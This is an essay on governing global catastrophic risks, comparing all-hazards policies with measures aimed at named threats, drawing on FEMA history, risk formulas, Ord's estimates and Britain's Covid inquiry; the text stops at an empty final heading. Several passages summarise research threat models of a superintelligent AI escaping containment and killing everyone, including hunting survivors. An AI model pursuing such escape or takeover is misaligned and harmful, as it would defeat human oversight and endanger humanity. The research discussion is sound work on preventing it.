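# Global Catastrophic Risk Governance Without Naming Specific Threats, and the Case for Naming Them

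## What does it mean to govern catastrophic risk without naming the threat?

Global catastrophic risk is the risk of events that would seriously harm human civilisation across the world. The usual examples are nuclear war, pandemics, extreme climate change, asteroid impacts and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). People who want governments to prepare for such events can use general framing, which presents a proposal as protection against catastrophes in general, or threat-specific framing, which presents it as protection against one named threat. The choice affects who will support a proposal. It may also affect how much risk the proposal removes, but wording that wins support does not necessarily make people safer.

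The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) once requested nearly the same budget under both framings. For fiscal year 1983 it asked Congress for $252 million for civil defence against nuclear attack. The programme relied heavily on "crisis relocation", moving people out of likely target areas as an international confrontation developed. Opponents called it part of a strategy for fighting nuclear wars, and Congress granted $147.8 million. A year later FEMA asked for $253 million under a new heading, the Integrated Emergency Management System. The money would now prepare communities for tornadoes, hurricanes, chemical accidents and nuclear power plant accidents as well as nuclear attack. Blanchard, who recounts this in *American Civil Defense 1945–1984* (1986), was a civil defence planner at FEMA, which published his history.

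Some of the work changed along with the wording. Planners who had drawn up relocation plans for a nuclear crisis were to help towns plan evacuations for any hazard that gave enough warning. Surveyors looking for fallout shelters would also note which buildings could withstand a hurricane. In Congress, two House subcommittee chairmen saw new words and names but no significant change of substance, the House Appropriations Committee still doubted that relocation would work, and the Senate Armed Services Committee told FEMA that the funds were for preparedness against nuclear attack. The final sum was $169 million, a real increase of about nine per cent, compared with six per cent the year before. That difference is too small to credit to the wording. The new description did give more people something to gain, since a tornado-prone town has its own reasons to want an evacuation plan, and Blanchard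 reports early signs that the communities which had started on multi-hazard plans liked them.

### Definitions and thresholds

A hazard, or threat, is a source of possible harm, such as a pathogen, a volcano or a technology. Researchers disagree about how much harm makes a catastrophe global. Baum and Barrett, who founded a think tank called the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, refer to significant harm to global human civilisation without specifying an amount. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), written for the United Nations' disaster office, collects numerical thresholds that others have proposed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković set theirs at 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses. In 2016 the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish charity, raised the death toll to a tenth of the world's population, now more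 than 800 million people. In 2022 Luke Kemp and colleagues proposed a quarter, together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food, to distinguish unprecedented catastrophes from those humanity has already been through.

Sundaram and Mani call the first two of these figures arbitrary, and the figure a writer picks determines which events qualify. COVID-19 killed about 7 million people by the count they cite and perhaps 20 million by the highest estimates, so it may pass the 10-million mark but falls far short of a tenth of humanity. Even the 1918 influenza pandemic killed only 5.4 per cent of the people then alive, using the highest estimate of 100 million deaths.

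Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Most writers treat it as a subset of global catastrophic risk. A war that killed a third of humanity would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one if the survivors' descendants rebuilt.

All these definitions describe an outcome and leave the cause open, which makes general framing workable in law. A drafter can write "any event that could kill a tenth of the population" to cover hazards that nobody has thought of yet. But the phrase is hard to act on, because an official cannot tell from a death toll whether to buy vaccines or telescopes.

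The hazard is also only part of what determines the outcome. In a scheme that Shahar Avin and colleagues published in 2018, a catastrophe needs a critical system that fails, a way for the damage to spread round the world, and a failure to prevent or contain it. Their example is an asteroid strike, which becomes a global catastrophe if nobody can deflect the asteroid, the impact throws up a vast cloud of dust, and the dust blocks enough sunlight to ruin harvests. A very large volcanic eruption could ruin harvests in much the same way, as could soot from cities burning after a nuclear war. Someone who works on emergency food supplies can therefore be useful in all three cases without caring much which one comes.

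### Four degrees of naming

A text can be more or less specific about threats, and four degrees are worth telling apart.

A policy on catastrophic risk can avoid naming any threat. In *What can governments and policy makers do to promote inclusiveness in risk governance?*, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, tells governments to frame national policy for "all-hazards risk management".

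A law can keep a general scope and list some threats as examples. The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 does this, and its examples include pandemics, nuclear war, supervolcanoes and "emerging technologies". Such a list doesn't legally exclude other threats, but readers may treat it as the full set to cover. The assessment that followed, which the research organisation RAND (2024) wrote for the Department of Homeland Security, covered six threats. Five match examples in the Act almost word for word, and the sixth, AI, replaces "emerging technologies".

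Governing catastrophic risk without naming the threat can mean naming a class of threat but not its members. The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, does this through a general purpose criterion, which bans the use of biology for non-peaceful purposes, whatever the organism. Member states have repeatedly affirmed that the ban extends to every relevant scientific advance, according to *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024). The ban therefore covers engineered pathogens, which are disease-causing organisms deliberately altered or built in a laboratory, without naming them.

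Or it can name one threat and stop there, as governments did in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Label, scope and work

A policy's public label, legal scope and actual work can differ in how specific they are about the threat. The label is what the policy's backers call it, the scope is what the law allows or requires officials to do, and the work is what officials end up doing. In FEMA's 1984 budget, the label covered every hazard, senators limited the scope to nuclear attack, and the work covered more than nuclear attack but not every hazard.

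A general label can also be attached to a targeted measure, one that reduces the risk from a single hazard. Suppose a parliament passes a Catastrophe Resilience Act, and its only funded programme requires companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA so that nobody can buy the parts of a dangerous virus. Because the title names no threat, someone who read only the title would take the Act for a broad policy, but the funded work addresses only engineered pathogens.

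American civil defence, by contrast, kept its nuclear name between 1972 and 1981 while its work shifted from nuclear attack to other hazards and back. In 1972 the Nixon administration adopted a "dual-use" policy, which let local officials use civil defence money to plan for natural disasters. According to Blanchard, many local directors then lost all interest in nuclear attack, and the federal government grew lax about checking that the money bought anything useful in a war. In the budget for 1977, the White House budget office cut the funding request and limited federal help to attack preparedness. Congress did not settle the legal scope until 1981, when it allowed spending on peacetime disasters as long as this did not detract from preparation for attack.

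Both episodes belong to the history of all-hazards policy, which is designed to work against many hazards at once. The term comes from emergency management. Whatever disaster strikes a town, its people need warnings, shelter, medical care, food and water, so it makes little sense to keep a separate warning system for each kind of disaster. State and local governments, which had to do most of this work, pressed for a single federal agency, and in 1979 the Carter administration merged five bodies into FEMA. Health agencies reason similarly. After COVID-19, *An All-Hazards Policy Brief Series*, from the Barcelona research institute ISGlobal, recommended preparing for health and environmental crises in similar ways, no matter where they come from.

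In practice, though, "all hazards" has tended to mean mainly natural hazards. James Lee Witt, who took over FEMA in 1993, folded what remained of civil defence into the agency's all-hazards mission, and his 18-page plan for reorganising FEMA did not mention civil defence. By then, according to *How FEMA Could Lose America's Next Great War*, an essay in the journal *Homeland Security Affairs*, "all hazards" had become synonymous with natural disasters. The essay's title suggests it is not neutral, but the same pattern appears elsewhere. Rhodes and Kemp found that the UN's disaster office and the general agreement it oversees, the Sendai Framework for 2015 to 2030, both centred on natural hazards well below the catastrophic scale, and they doubted that either had much of a mandate for anything worse. Floods happen more often than nuclear wars, so an agency with a general brief tends to spend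 its time on them.

### From emergency management to catastrophic risk

Writers on catastrophic risk took up the all-hazards idea in earnest in 2023. That year the UN disaster office and three partners published *Hazards with escalation potential*, which looks for features that the worst hazards share, such as the ability to hit several systems at once and to overwhelm the usual means of coping. Rumtin Sepasspour, a former policy official in the Australian prime minister's department, went further in *All-Hazards Policy for Global Catastrophic Risk* and set out what such a policy would contain. He argues that governments usually take up one catastrophic risk at a time and so miss measures that would help with several. Sepasspour has a stake in the matter because he co-founded Global Shield, an organisation that lobbies for all-hazards policy.

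His report distinguishes overarching policy from cross-cutting policy. Overarching policy manages catastrophic risks as a set. The clearest example is a national risk assessment, in which a government asks which catastrophes could reach the country, how likely and how bad each would be, and who is responsible for what. Common warning protocols and recovery plans are also overarching policies. All of this requires someone in government to be responsible for the whole set, and it is hard to see how they could be without a general term for it.

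Cross-cutting policy starts from an ordinary field of government that is connected to several of the risks. Sepasspour includes both fields that can raise or lower catastrophic risks and fields that such risks would disrupt, such as foreign policy, finance, health and infrastructure. Relations between the great powers, for example, affect the chance of nuclear war and how recklessly states compete over new technology, while a solar storm or a war could disrupt the electricity supply by bringing down the grid. An energy ministry can protect its transformers under the heading of energy security without ever mentioning catastrophe. Cross-cutting policy can therefore do without both a named threat and a general label, whereas overarching policy can hardly do without both.

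Both rest on a claim about causes. Sepasspour (2023) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that nuclear weapons, pandemics and new technologies, though seemingly separate problems, stem from common drivers such as geopolitical competition and economic growth. This goes well beyond what emergency managers had claimed. They argued that disasters require similar responses, since people need shelter after most of them. It does not follow that the disasters have a common origin, or that one policy could prevent them all.

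### A world governed hazard by hazard

International governance has mostly developed around named hazards. Rhodes and Kemp, then both at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, mapped it in about 2019, and their map is still the most complete account of the system that advocates of general framing want to add to. They recorded which treaties, international bodies, expert networks and company initiatives each hazard had and which it lacked.

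| Hazard | Arrangements in about 2019 | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Many treaties; inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency | Arsenals still large enough for a nuclear winter; little planning for the aftermath |
| Climate change | UN climate convention, Paris Agreement, scientific panel, dedicated funds | No mechanism for tipping points or extreme warming |
| Pandemics, biological and chemical weapons | Two weapons conventions; International Health Regulations | No verification for biological weapons; weak national capacities |
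| Asteroid impact | UN space committee; expert groups for warning and deflection | Little preparation for an actual impact |
| Supervolcanic eruption | Scientific networks and observatories | No global body with a mandate; no standard alert levels |
| Solar geoengineering (reflecting sunlight to cool the planet) | Non-binding decisions; a treaty on military uses only | No binding rules for nearly all civilian uses |
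| Advanced AI | Self-regulation by companies; expert communities | No direct governance under international law |
| Unknown risks | Scattered foresight exercises | No established arrangements |

More dangerous risks do not necessarily have more rules. Rhodes and Kemp estimate that supervolcanic eruptions occur about once every 17,000 years and globally catastrophic asteroid impacts about once every several hundred thousand, yet the institutions for dealing with asteroids are better developed. Staffing is also uneven, with about 500 people working for the body that oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention and three for the unit that supports the Biological Weapons Convention. Having many treaties does not guarantee much protection either. Climate change had one of the fullest sets of institutions among the risks mapped, but emissions were still heading for dangerous warming.

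Rhodes and Kemp found another gap, which matters more for general framing. For many hazards, coping with the aftermath would depend on general disaster arrangements, which they judged unlikely to be adequate for a nuclear war or a supervolcano. No central body had the power to foresee global catastrophes or coordinate the response to one. The regimes for named threats therefore relied on a general system that barely existed at the scale required.

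Since then governance has mostly changed one hazard at a time, and Sundaram and Mani still described it as "per-hazard" in May 2025. Asteroid defence has advanced the most. A NASA spacecraft changed an asteroid's course in 2022, and when astronomers gave a newly found asteroid more than a one per cent chance of hitting the Earth, the international warning network shared data with governments until further observations ruled out a collision. In April 2025 the member states of the World Health Organization finished negotiating a pandemic agreement after more than three years. Nuclear governance has weakened. New START, the last major treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. Days earlier, the *Bulletin's* scientists had lamented its coming expiry in a statement covered in Live Science's *'Doomsday Clock' ticks 4 seconds closer to midnight*.

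AI technology has changed the most, and its governance started from almost nothing. Rhodes and Kemp called the development of high-level machine intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most tasks, "ungoverned". They cited a 2017 survey of 45 projects aiming to build it, of which only 15 were directly involved in safety research. Lawmakers have since begun to regulate AI. The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and puts duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A month later, the Council of Europe opened a treaty on AI, human rights and democracy for signature. Neither sets up a worldwide inspectorate like the one that checks civil nuclear activities. In 2025, Sundaram and Mani still counted AI among the most notable gaps, although many institutions had been proposed by then. One review sorted the proposals into seven types of institution,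 including panels to build scientific consensus and agencies to enforce restrictions.

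## When does a measure against all catastrophes reduce more risk than a measure against one?

Suppose a government has a fixed sum to spend on catastrophic risk. It could store enough grain to feed its people through a year without a harvest, or build telescopes that find dangerous asteroids early enough for a spacecraft to deflect them. The grain would help after any disaster that ruined harvests, including ones nobody has thought of, though it would prevent none of them. The telescopes would help only with asteroids but might remove most of that risk. Which purchase does more good depends on how large each risk is and how much of it the purchase removes.

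In *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, Baum and Barrett (2018) score an action by how much it reduces the probability of a global catastrophe, divided by its cost. The score doesn't depend on which catastrophe the action prevents, so a measure that slightly reduces many risks can score as well as one that greatly reduces a single risk. A government with a limited budget then has to choose the set of measures that reduces the probability most for the money available, which mathematicians call a knapsack problem. One expensive measure might use up the whole budget, or several less expensive ones might reduce the probability more together.

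Baum and Barrett see a further advantage in actions that work against several risks. If an action reduces two risks, it matters less which is larger, and that helps a government that has no reliable numbers. For example, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a RAND study, required by US law, of six hazards, found estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century ranging from negligible to more than 80 per cent.

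### How one measure can reduce many risks

If several risks have a common cause, acting on that cause should reduce them all. Willis and colleagues name four factors that affect all six hazards they consider: technological change, immature global governance, stalled human development, and the hazards' effects on one another. Advances in biology, for example, make it easier both to build a dangerous pathogen and to produce a vaccine. Where development stalls, societies grow less stable, which makes conflict more likely and international cooperation harder. A severe pandemic could raise the risk of nuclear war, and a world recovering from either would struggle to mount a mission against an approaching asteroid. Common drivers are also the subject of UNDRR's 2023 report on hazards with escalation potential.

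These factors don't affect every hazard in the same way. Technology and poor governance affect how well people cope after a volcano erupts, but they don't cause the eruption. Even where a shared factor does cause the hazard, a ministry can't simply buy better global governance as it can buy grain. Willis and colleagues were assessing risks more than ways of managing them, and they drew the four factors from comparing their six assessments. The factors are therefore a reasonable guide to where general measures might work, but they don't show how well those measures would work.

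The case for general measures is more concrete when they address consequences that many catastrophes share, such as the loss of food, electricity or a working government. Baum and Barrett describe two ways to prepare. One is to keep civilisation running, for instance by holding spare capacity in supply chains that now operate with almost none. Spare parts and stocks help after any event that damages factories, stops ships or keeps workers at home. The other is to help survivors if civilisation fails, with local food stores and ways of growing food without normal sunlight or trade. Some of these measures cover fewer catastrophes than they seem to. For example, hardening an electricity grid protects it against solar storms and the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear weapon, but doesn't help in a pandemic.

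Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, put the same idea into a formula adapted from disaster studies:

risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

In an earthquake zone, the earthquake is the hazard, a building that cannot withstand it is a vulnerability, and the building's position in the zone is the exposure. Risk is the product of the three, so stronger buildings reduce it even though nobody can stop the earthquake. Liu and colleagues argue that researchers on existential risk have concentrated on hazards and tended to imagine one spectacular event. They draw on histories of civilisational collapse to describe the "boring apocalypses" of their title, in which decline could be slow and have many causes, and a small shock could topple an already weak society.

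Their examples of vulnerability include the world's dependence on a few staple crops, public distrust of the authorities, and the American practice of keeping nuclear missiles ready to launch on a warning that might be false. Distrust would hamper both vaccination campaigns and evacuations, so reducing it would be a general measure. Launch-on-warning matters mainly for nuclear war, and the lack of an asteroid defence, also on their list, matters only for asteroids. A government that looks for vulnerabilities will therefore find both specific and general measures to take. The scheme can help it find vulnerabilities, but not estimate how much risk fixing each one would remove.

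Liu and colleagues also think a simple technical fix can make matters worse, because politicians who have paid for vaccine factories or AI safety research may feel they have dealt with the problem and neglect harder institutional reforms. But this is a guess about how politicians behave, and a general measure could give them the same false comfort.

Food stocks would help in any disaster that interrupts the food supply, including one that nobody has foreseen, whereas a measure aimed at a known threat would help with an unforeseen one only by luck. Willis and colleagues recommend measures that address several risks partly because these may provide some protection against surprises. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, lists larger stockpiles among the options, along with protecting people and knowledge so that survivors could rebuild. But it says it has no strong understanding of how extra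 money would reduce risk.

### Prevention, response and resilience

Whether a measure can be general depends partly on when it acts. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), describe three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting. Response stops one that has started from becoming global. Resilience stops a global catastrophe from ending in extinction, because enough people survive and recover. A threat has to get through all three layers to cause extinction, so the probability is a product:

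chance of extinction = chance that a catastrophe starts × chance that it then becomes global × chance that it then causes extinction

Suppose an invented threat has a 10 per cent chance of starting, a 50 per cent chance of then becoming global and a 2 per cent chance of then killing everyone, which makes the chance of extinction 0.1 per cent. Halving any of the three factors halves that result, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise asking which factor can be halved most often for the money. A large asteroid's chance of becoming a global threat is close to 1, because people can do little to keep the damage local once it hits. Money for asteroids should therefore go to deflection, which is prevention, and to food supplies, which are resilience. For threats that every layer of defence has a decent chance of stopping, a large budget should cover all three layers, since the cheapest improvements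 in any one layer soon run out, though a small budget may do best in a single layer.

Prevention tends to be specific because it usually addresses a catastrophe's cause, and causes differ. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues compare an asteroid strike with a nuclear war that begins when a faulty warning system reports an attack. Neither telescopes nor better warning software would help prevent both. Resilience, by contrast, tends to be general because catastrophes with different causes can have similar effects. Both of these could ruin harvests, and the same food stores and emergency crops would help after either.

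Some preventive measures are exceptions. Restricting access to dangerous information could prevent many kinds of attack by small groups. Baum and Barrett note that cleaner energy and farming would reduce several environmental risks at once, and they cite a proposal for one treaty to cover all catastrophic risks from new technologies, with common rules on laboratory safety and on overseeing scientific publications. Each of these measures applies across a family of related risks, but none would stop an asteroid.

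Some events also weaken the defences against other risks. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of the deadliest accident in aviation history, when two aircraft collided on a runway in Tenerife. A terrorist attack at another airport had forced planes to divert there, and the congestion prevented them from using separate routes for taxiing and take-off. A regional war might similarly make governments less able to cooperate against a pandemic. Preventing regional wars would then reduce extinction risk even if no such war could itself cause extinction. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave open whether the next pound does most good against a single risk, a group of risks or an underlying weakness like this.

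### Does resilience help against a hostile AI system?

Food stores would probably help very little against one kind of AI disaster. Baum and Barrett consider artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much more intelligent than people, and suppose that it might kill everyone in pursuit of its goals, even without ill will and however much people resisted. In that case, no one would survive to use the food.

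Cotton-Barratt and colleagues explain why such a threat might get through the last layer when others would not. A pandemic that kills most of humanity may miss a remote island, but an intelligent adversary can look for the island, anticipate the survivors' plans and act against them. The paper calls this kind of threat an agency risk, a category that also includes people who want to kill everyone. Willis and colleagues gave a different reason for marking response and recovery as "not applicable" to AI. They thought the possible pathways and outcomes were too uncertain to plan for.

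That leaves prevention, which for this disaster is mostly specific to AI. Baum and Barrett set out the conditions in a fault tree, a diagram of everything that must go wrong before an accident happens. Someone must build an AI that can improve itself, and efforts to contain it must fail. Its designers must also fail to give it safe goals, and it must not adopt safe goals on its own. Finally, it must not be deterred by people, another AI or anything else. Unlike a grain reserve, work on containment or safe goals could prevent one of these conditions from being met.

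AI could also cause a catastrophe indirectly. Willis and colleagues expect it to amplify other risks, for instance by helping someone create a pathogen or by making a nuclear conflict more likely to escalate. Hospitals and shelters would then be as useful as in a pandemic or war that didn't involve AI. Liu and colleagues add slower harms, such as mass unemployment and automated propaganda, which might damage international relations so much that governments could no longer cooperate on other dangers.

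General measures can also help prevent an AI disaster. Liu and colleagues cite research suggesting that an arms race might lead states to deploy powerful AI before testing it, so better relations between states might reduce that risk along with the risk of war. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues allow that isolated refuges with permanent staff might improve the odds of survival even against a hostile AI. A general measure is therefore likely to reduce AI risk, but by a smaller proportion than it reduces the risk from volcanoes or nuclear war. The size of that difference depends on how much of the AI risk comes from a takeover that leaves nobody alive.

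### Comparing two measures at equal cost

With these pieces it is possible to say exactly when a general measure does better. Number the threats 1 to n, and let rᵢ be the probability that threat i causes a catastrophe in the period of interest. A general measure removes a share gᵢ of each risk. A targeted measure of the same cost removes a share s of a single risk, r_k. The general measure reduces more risk when

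g₁r₁ + g₂r₂ + … + gₙrₙ > s × r_k

Each side is a reduction in the probability of catastrophe, which is Baum and Barrett's score with the cost cancelled out. Adding the reductions is a good approximation when the probabilities are small.

A general measure that removes a share g of every risk reduces total risk more than a measure that removes a share s of a single risk, r_k, when g divided by s exceeds r_k divided by the sum of all the risks. For example, if that single risk makes up 30 per cent of the total, g must be more than 30 per cent of s.

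In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. He put the risk from AI whose goals conflict with ours at 1 in 10, from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, and from human activities that nobody has yet foreseen at another 1 in 30. He gave other man-made risks, as a group, 1 in 50. He put nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage at 1 in 1,000 each, and natural pandemics and supervolcanoes at about 1 in 10,000 each. These estimates add up to about 0.19, of which AI is 0.10. Ord's own total is a little lower, about 1 in 6, because simple addition counts some futures twice.

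Suppose a targeted measure removes a tenth of the AI risk, which lowers the total risk by one percentage point. A general measure that cuts every risk by the same proportion must remove about 5.3 per cent of each to match it, which is 53 per cent of the targeted measure's proportional effect. If the general measure does nothing about AI, it can act only on the other nine percentage points of risk and must remove about 11.1 per cent of them. Its proportional effect must then be 111 per cent of the targeted measure's, while the same money is spread over many more problems. A general measure that works a quarter as well on AI as on everything else must remove about 8.7 per cent of the non-AI risks, or 87 per cent of the targeted measure's proportional effect.

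A general measure beats measures aimed at most other risks in Ord's list far more easily. To match a measure against engineered pandemics, a uniform measure needs only 18 per cent of its proportional effect. To match one against nuclear war, it needs about half of one per cent. Unforeseen risks also favour general measures, since they make up about a sixth of Ord's total and no targeted measure can be designed for them.

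Ord's small risk estimates for natural hazards already reflect his assumption that humanity would usually survive them. Willis and colleagues put the chance of a supereruption, the largest class of volcanic eruption, at 6.7 in 100,000 a year, or about 0.7 per cent a century. If this estimate and Ord's are both right, fewer than one supereruption in sixty would permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Someone who cares about every global catastrophe, including those from which humanity would recover, would give volcanoes and nuclear war more weight than they have in Ord's table.

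The table shows how much this matters, using median forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament in 2022 and asked specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, about catastrophe and extinction by 2100. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The last two columns give the proportional effect that a general measure needs, compared with a targeted measure on AI.

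| Forecast | Risk from all causes | Risk from AI | Needed if the general measure works equally on every risk | Needed if it does nothing about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, existential catastrophe within 100 years | 19% (sum) | 10% | 53% | 111% |
| Specialists, extinction by 2100 | 6% | 3% | 50% | 100% |
| Specialists, catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 12% | 60% | 150% |
| Superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | 1% | 0.38% | 38% | 61% |
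| Superforecasters, catastrophe by 2100 | 9% | 2.1% | 23% | 30% |

The ratios are rough, partly because the specialists' AI figures come only from AI specialists, while their totals come from specialists of all kinds. But the same general measure could reduce more risk than a targeted measure on AI by the superforecasters' numbers, and less by the specialists'. The superforecasters thought nuclear war, at about 4 per cent, was a likelier source of catastrophe than AI, so by their estimates a targeted measure on nuclear war would be harder for a general measure to beat than one on AI.

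All these forecasts predate most of the recent progress in AI, which the tournament's participants underestimated. The superforecasters' median date for an AI system reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, and the specialists expected it around 2030. AI systems reached it in 2025. This is a reason to hesitate before relying on the bottom rows of the table, although people who misjudge how fast AI improves may still be right about how likely it is to kill people.

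The shares g and s are even less certain than the risks, and they can be negative. A measure that affects many risks has more chances to make one of them worse. Liu and colleagues describe how AI-enhanced surveillance might catch someone engineering a pandemic, but might also help a totalitarian government find its opponents, or expose hidden nuclear forces and so make a first strike more tempting. Similarly, Baum and Barrett describe how superintelligent AI might solve many other catastrophic risks if its goals were safe, but cause a catastrophe if they were not.

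### Allowing for the chance of adoption

A measure that no government adopts reduces no risk. To allow for this, multiply each side of the comparison by the chance of adoption, A for the general measure and B for the targeted one:

A × (g₁r₁ + g₂r₂ + … + gₙrₙ) > B × s × r_k

Suppose a general measure cuts every catastrophic risk by a quarter of the percentage by which an AI measure cuts AI risk. On Ord's estimates, the AI measure would remove about twice as much total risk if governments were certain to adopt either one. The general measure reduces more risk in expectation once it is a little more than twice as likely to pass, for example if it has a 45 per cent chance and the AI measure has a 20 per cent chance. But if the AI measure already has an even chance, the general one would need a chance above 100 per cent, which is impossible.

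Framing a proposal as protection against all catastrophes may attract politicians who have no interest in AI, or bore those who do. Either way, the words change A or B, but do not in themselves change how dangerous anything is or how well the measure works. General framing therefore helps most when it is only a label on a targeted measure, like the imaginary Catastrophe Resilience Act that pays for DNA screening, because the measure may gain votes without losing any of its effect.

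However, giving a policy a general label can also change what officials later work on. Agencies with an all-hazards brief have tended to shift their focus to floods and storms, as FEMA did. If a general label makes adoption 50% more likely, but officials then achieve half as much against the intended threat, the expected reduction in that risk falls by a quarter.

Baum and Barrett recommend another way to raise the chance of adoption, which they call mainstreaming. People who worked on natural hazards found that some vulnerable communities cared more about economic development than about hazards, so they built precautions against disaster into development plans. Baum and Barrett suggest doing the same for global catastrophes. For example, the 2014 crisis in Ukraine renewed interest in relations between the United States and Russia and created an opening to discuss nuclear war. Such a proposal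 relies on a specific worry that people already have, so it does not need a general label.

The comparison also leaves out the possibility that a government adopts both measures, in which case the success of one may help or hinder the other.

### Britain's influenza plan

Before 2020, many people in Britain and abroad thought it was one of the countries best prepared for a pandemic. Hallett (2024), who chairs the official Covid-19 inquiry, concluded in its first report, *Module 1 report*, that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. British officials represented each group of risks by a "reasonable worst-case scenario", and they had two for human infectious disease. In the 2019 assessment, one was an influenza pandemic that would kill 820,000 people in the UK, and the other was an outbreak of some other new disease that would kill 200. They had based the smaller scenario on SARS, a coronavirus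 disease that spread in 2002 and 2003 without becoming a pandemic. No scenario covered a new virus, other than influenza, that spread as widely as influenza can.

The choice of scenario affected how Britain prepared. Officials assumed that a pandemic would make large numbers of people ill whatever they did, so they planned to cope with the sick and the dead and gave little thought to stopping the spread. They had no system of testing, tracing and isolation that they could quickly expand. The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011, and ministers virtually abandoned it when Covid-19 arrived. According to successive risk assessments, the health department had a national plan for SARS. Hallett asked for the plan but did not receive it, and was not satisfied that it had ever existed.

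Hallett's findings support broader planning up to a point. A system for mass testing and tracing could have helped against many pathogens, natural or engineered, but it would do nothing about a volcano or a war. Britain needed a plan that covered infectious diseases in general. Her evidence on the state of the country before the pandemic supports wider measures, and fits Liu and colleagues' emphasis on vulnerability. High rates of heart disease, diabetes and obesity made the population more vulnerable, and health and social care were already running at close to or beyond capacity. A healthier population and some spare hospital beds would help in almost any emergency.

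The Welsh government made the opposite mistake. Its corporate risk register for 2019 called every type of civil emergency a "disruption event" and did not cover pandemic influenza specifically. Andrew Goodall, who later became its most senior civil servant, told the inquiry that the risks "were too generalised" and had probably given "some inappropriate assurance". The register covered only risks to the Welsh government's own work, and Wales relied on the UK-wide assessment for the rest. This is therefore a small piece of evidence, but it illustrates how a general category can leave officials with no particular countermeasure to check.

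Hallett wants planners to use several scenarios for each risk and to give less weight to likelihood, so that they also prepare for improbable events. Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's civil contingencies secretariat from 2016 to 2020, told her that the secretariat did not realistically have the capacity for multiple pandemic scenarios. Hammond said the British system relied on identifying the capabilities the country would need and adapting them quickly when something happened. That is a sensible argument for general preparedness, but the approach works only if the capabilities exist, and in 2020 Britain had no large tracing system to adapt.

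Since then the government has put more generic pandemic scenarios into its national assessment. Hallett also recommended a single ministerial committee in each of the UK's governments for emergencies that affect the whole of society, and the UK government reports that it has set one up.

Britain's experience cannot settle how either kind of planning would perform in a disaster many times larger than Covid-19. Not all the failures were about scope, either. According to the BBC's *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic*, a 2016 exercise called Cygnus had exposed large gaps in the country's readiness, but by June 2020 officials had completed only eight of the 22 recommendations that followed. A government can adopt a measure and still get much less from it than the g or s expected in the formula.

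### Fitting measures to hazards

For larger disasters, the best available guide is the work of Willis and colleagues, who arranged hazards by how far the harm would spread and how good the evidence is. Where the harm is regional and the evidence good, as with small asteroids or stronger hurricanes, they think the US government can begin organising useful responses with its existing planning systems. Evacuation and civil defence plans for a small asteroid would also be useful near an erupting Yellowstone or after a limited nuclear attack. For global nuclear war, engineered pandemics or AI that escapes human control, they conclude that governments need new kinds of measures and stronger institutions to carry them out.

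They also listed possible measures for each hazard. A selection shows how far prevention and recovery differ.

| Hazard | Making the event less likely | Response and recovery |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Develop safe systems; pause development until safety protocols exist | "Not applicable" |
| Asteroid or comet | Deflect or break up the object in space | Coordinate planetary defence; evacuate; make civilisation more resilient |
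| Nuclear war | Reduce tensions and arsenals | Store food and medicine; arrange for government to continue |
| Climate change | Cut greenhouse gas emissions | Expand existing response and recovery |
| Severe pandemic | Reduce risky contact with animals and unsafe laboratory work; vaccinate | Develop drugs and vaccines faster; improve strategic communications |
| Supervolcano | No credible option | Evacuate; plan for recovery; find replacement resources to sustain people; share observations and warnings |

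The middle column lists a different task for almost every hazard. Evacuation and emergency supplies appear more than once in the right-hand column, though faster vaccines help only against disease. This fits the argument that resilience is usually more general than prevention, but it is a weak test because the table shows what people could do, not how well it would work.

Willis and colleagues recommend a portfolio that favours actions addressing several risks wherever possible, because this lowers the total cost and gives some protection against surprises. The portfolio would also include tailored capabilities such as asteroid deflection, which has little other use. They advise testing whole portfolios against many imagined futures and choosing one that does tolerably well in most of them, rather than the best plan for a single forecast. A government could follow this advice without choosing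 between Ord's estimates and the superforecasters'.

The right mix of general and specific measures varies greatly by hazard. For catastrophic risk from AI, Willis and colleagues found no technical or logistical options like those they found for the other five hazards, which leaves regulation, policy and research, most of it specific to AI. Supervolcanoes are at the other extreme, because nobody has a credible way to prevent an eruption. Apart from monitoring the volcanoes, most of what a government can usefully do, such as planning evacuations and storing food, also helps with other hazards.

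## What happened to the United Nations plan for responding to any global shock?

When Rhodes and Kemp mapped the field around 2019, no central body could coordinate the world's response to a global catastrophe. In September 2021 António Guterres, the Secretary-General of the United Nations (UN), proposed an Emergency Platform to fill that gap. It would bring together governments, international agencies, companies and experts in any large enough crisis, whatever the cause. Governments received the idea well and spent much of 2024 negotiating over it, but the text they adopted that September does not mention it.

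Either the general term Guterres used or the new authority he asked for could have put governments off, so this is not clear evidence against general framing. Someone who favours naming threats could still point out that the same summit led to a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI.

### How the platform would have worked

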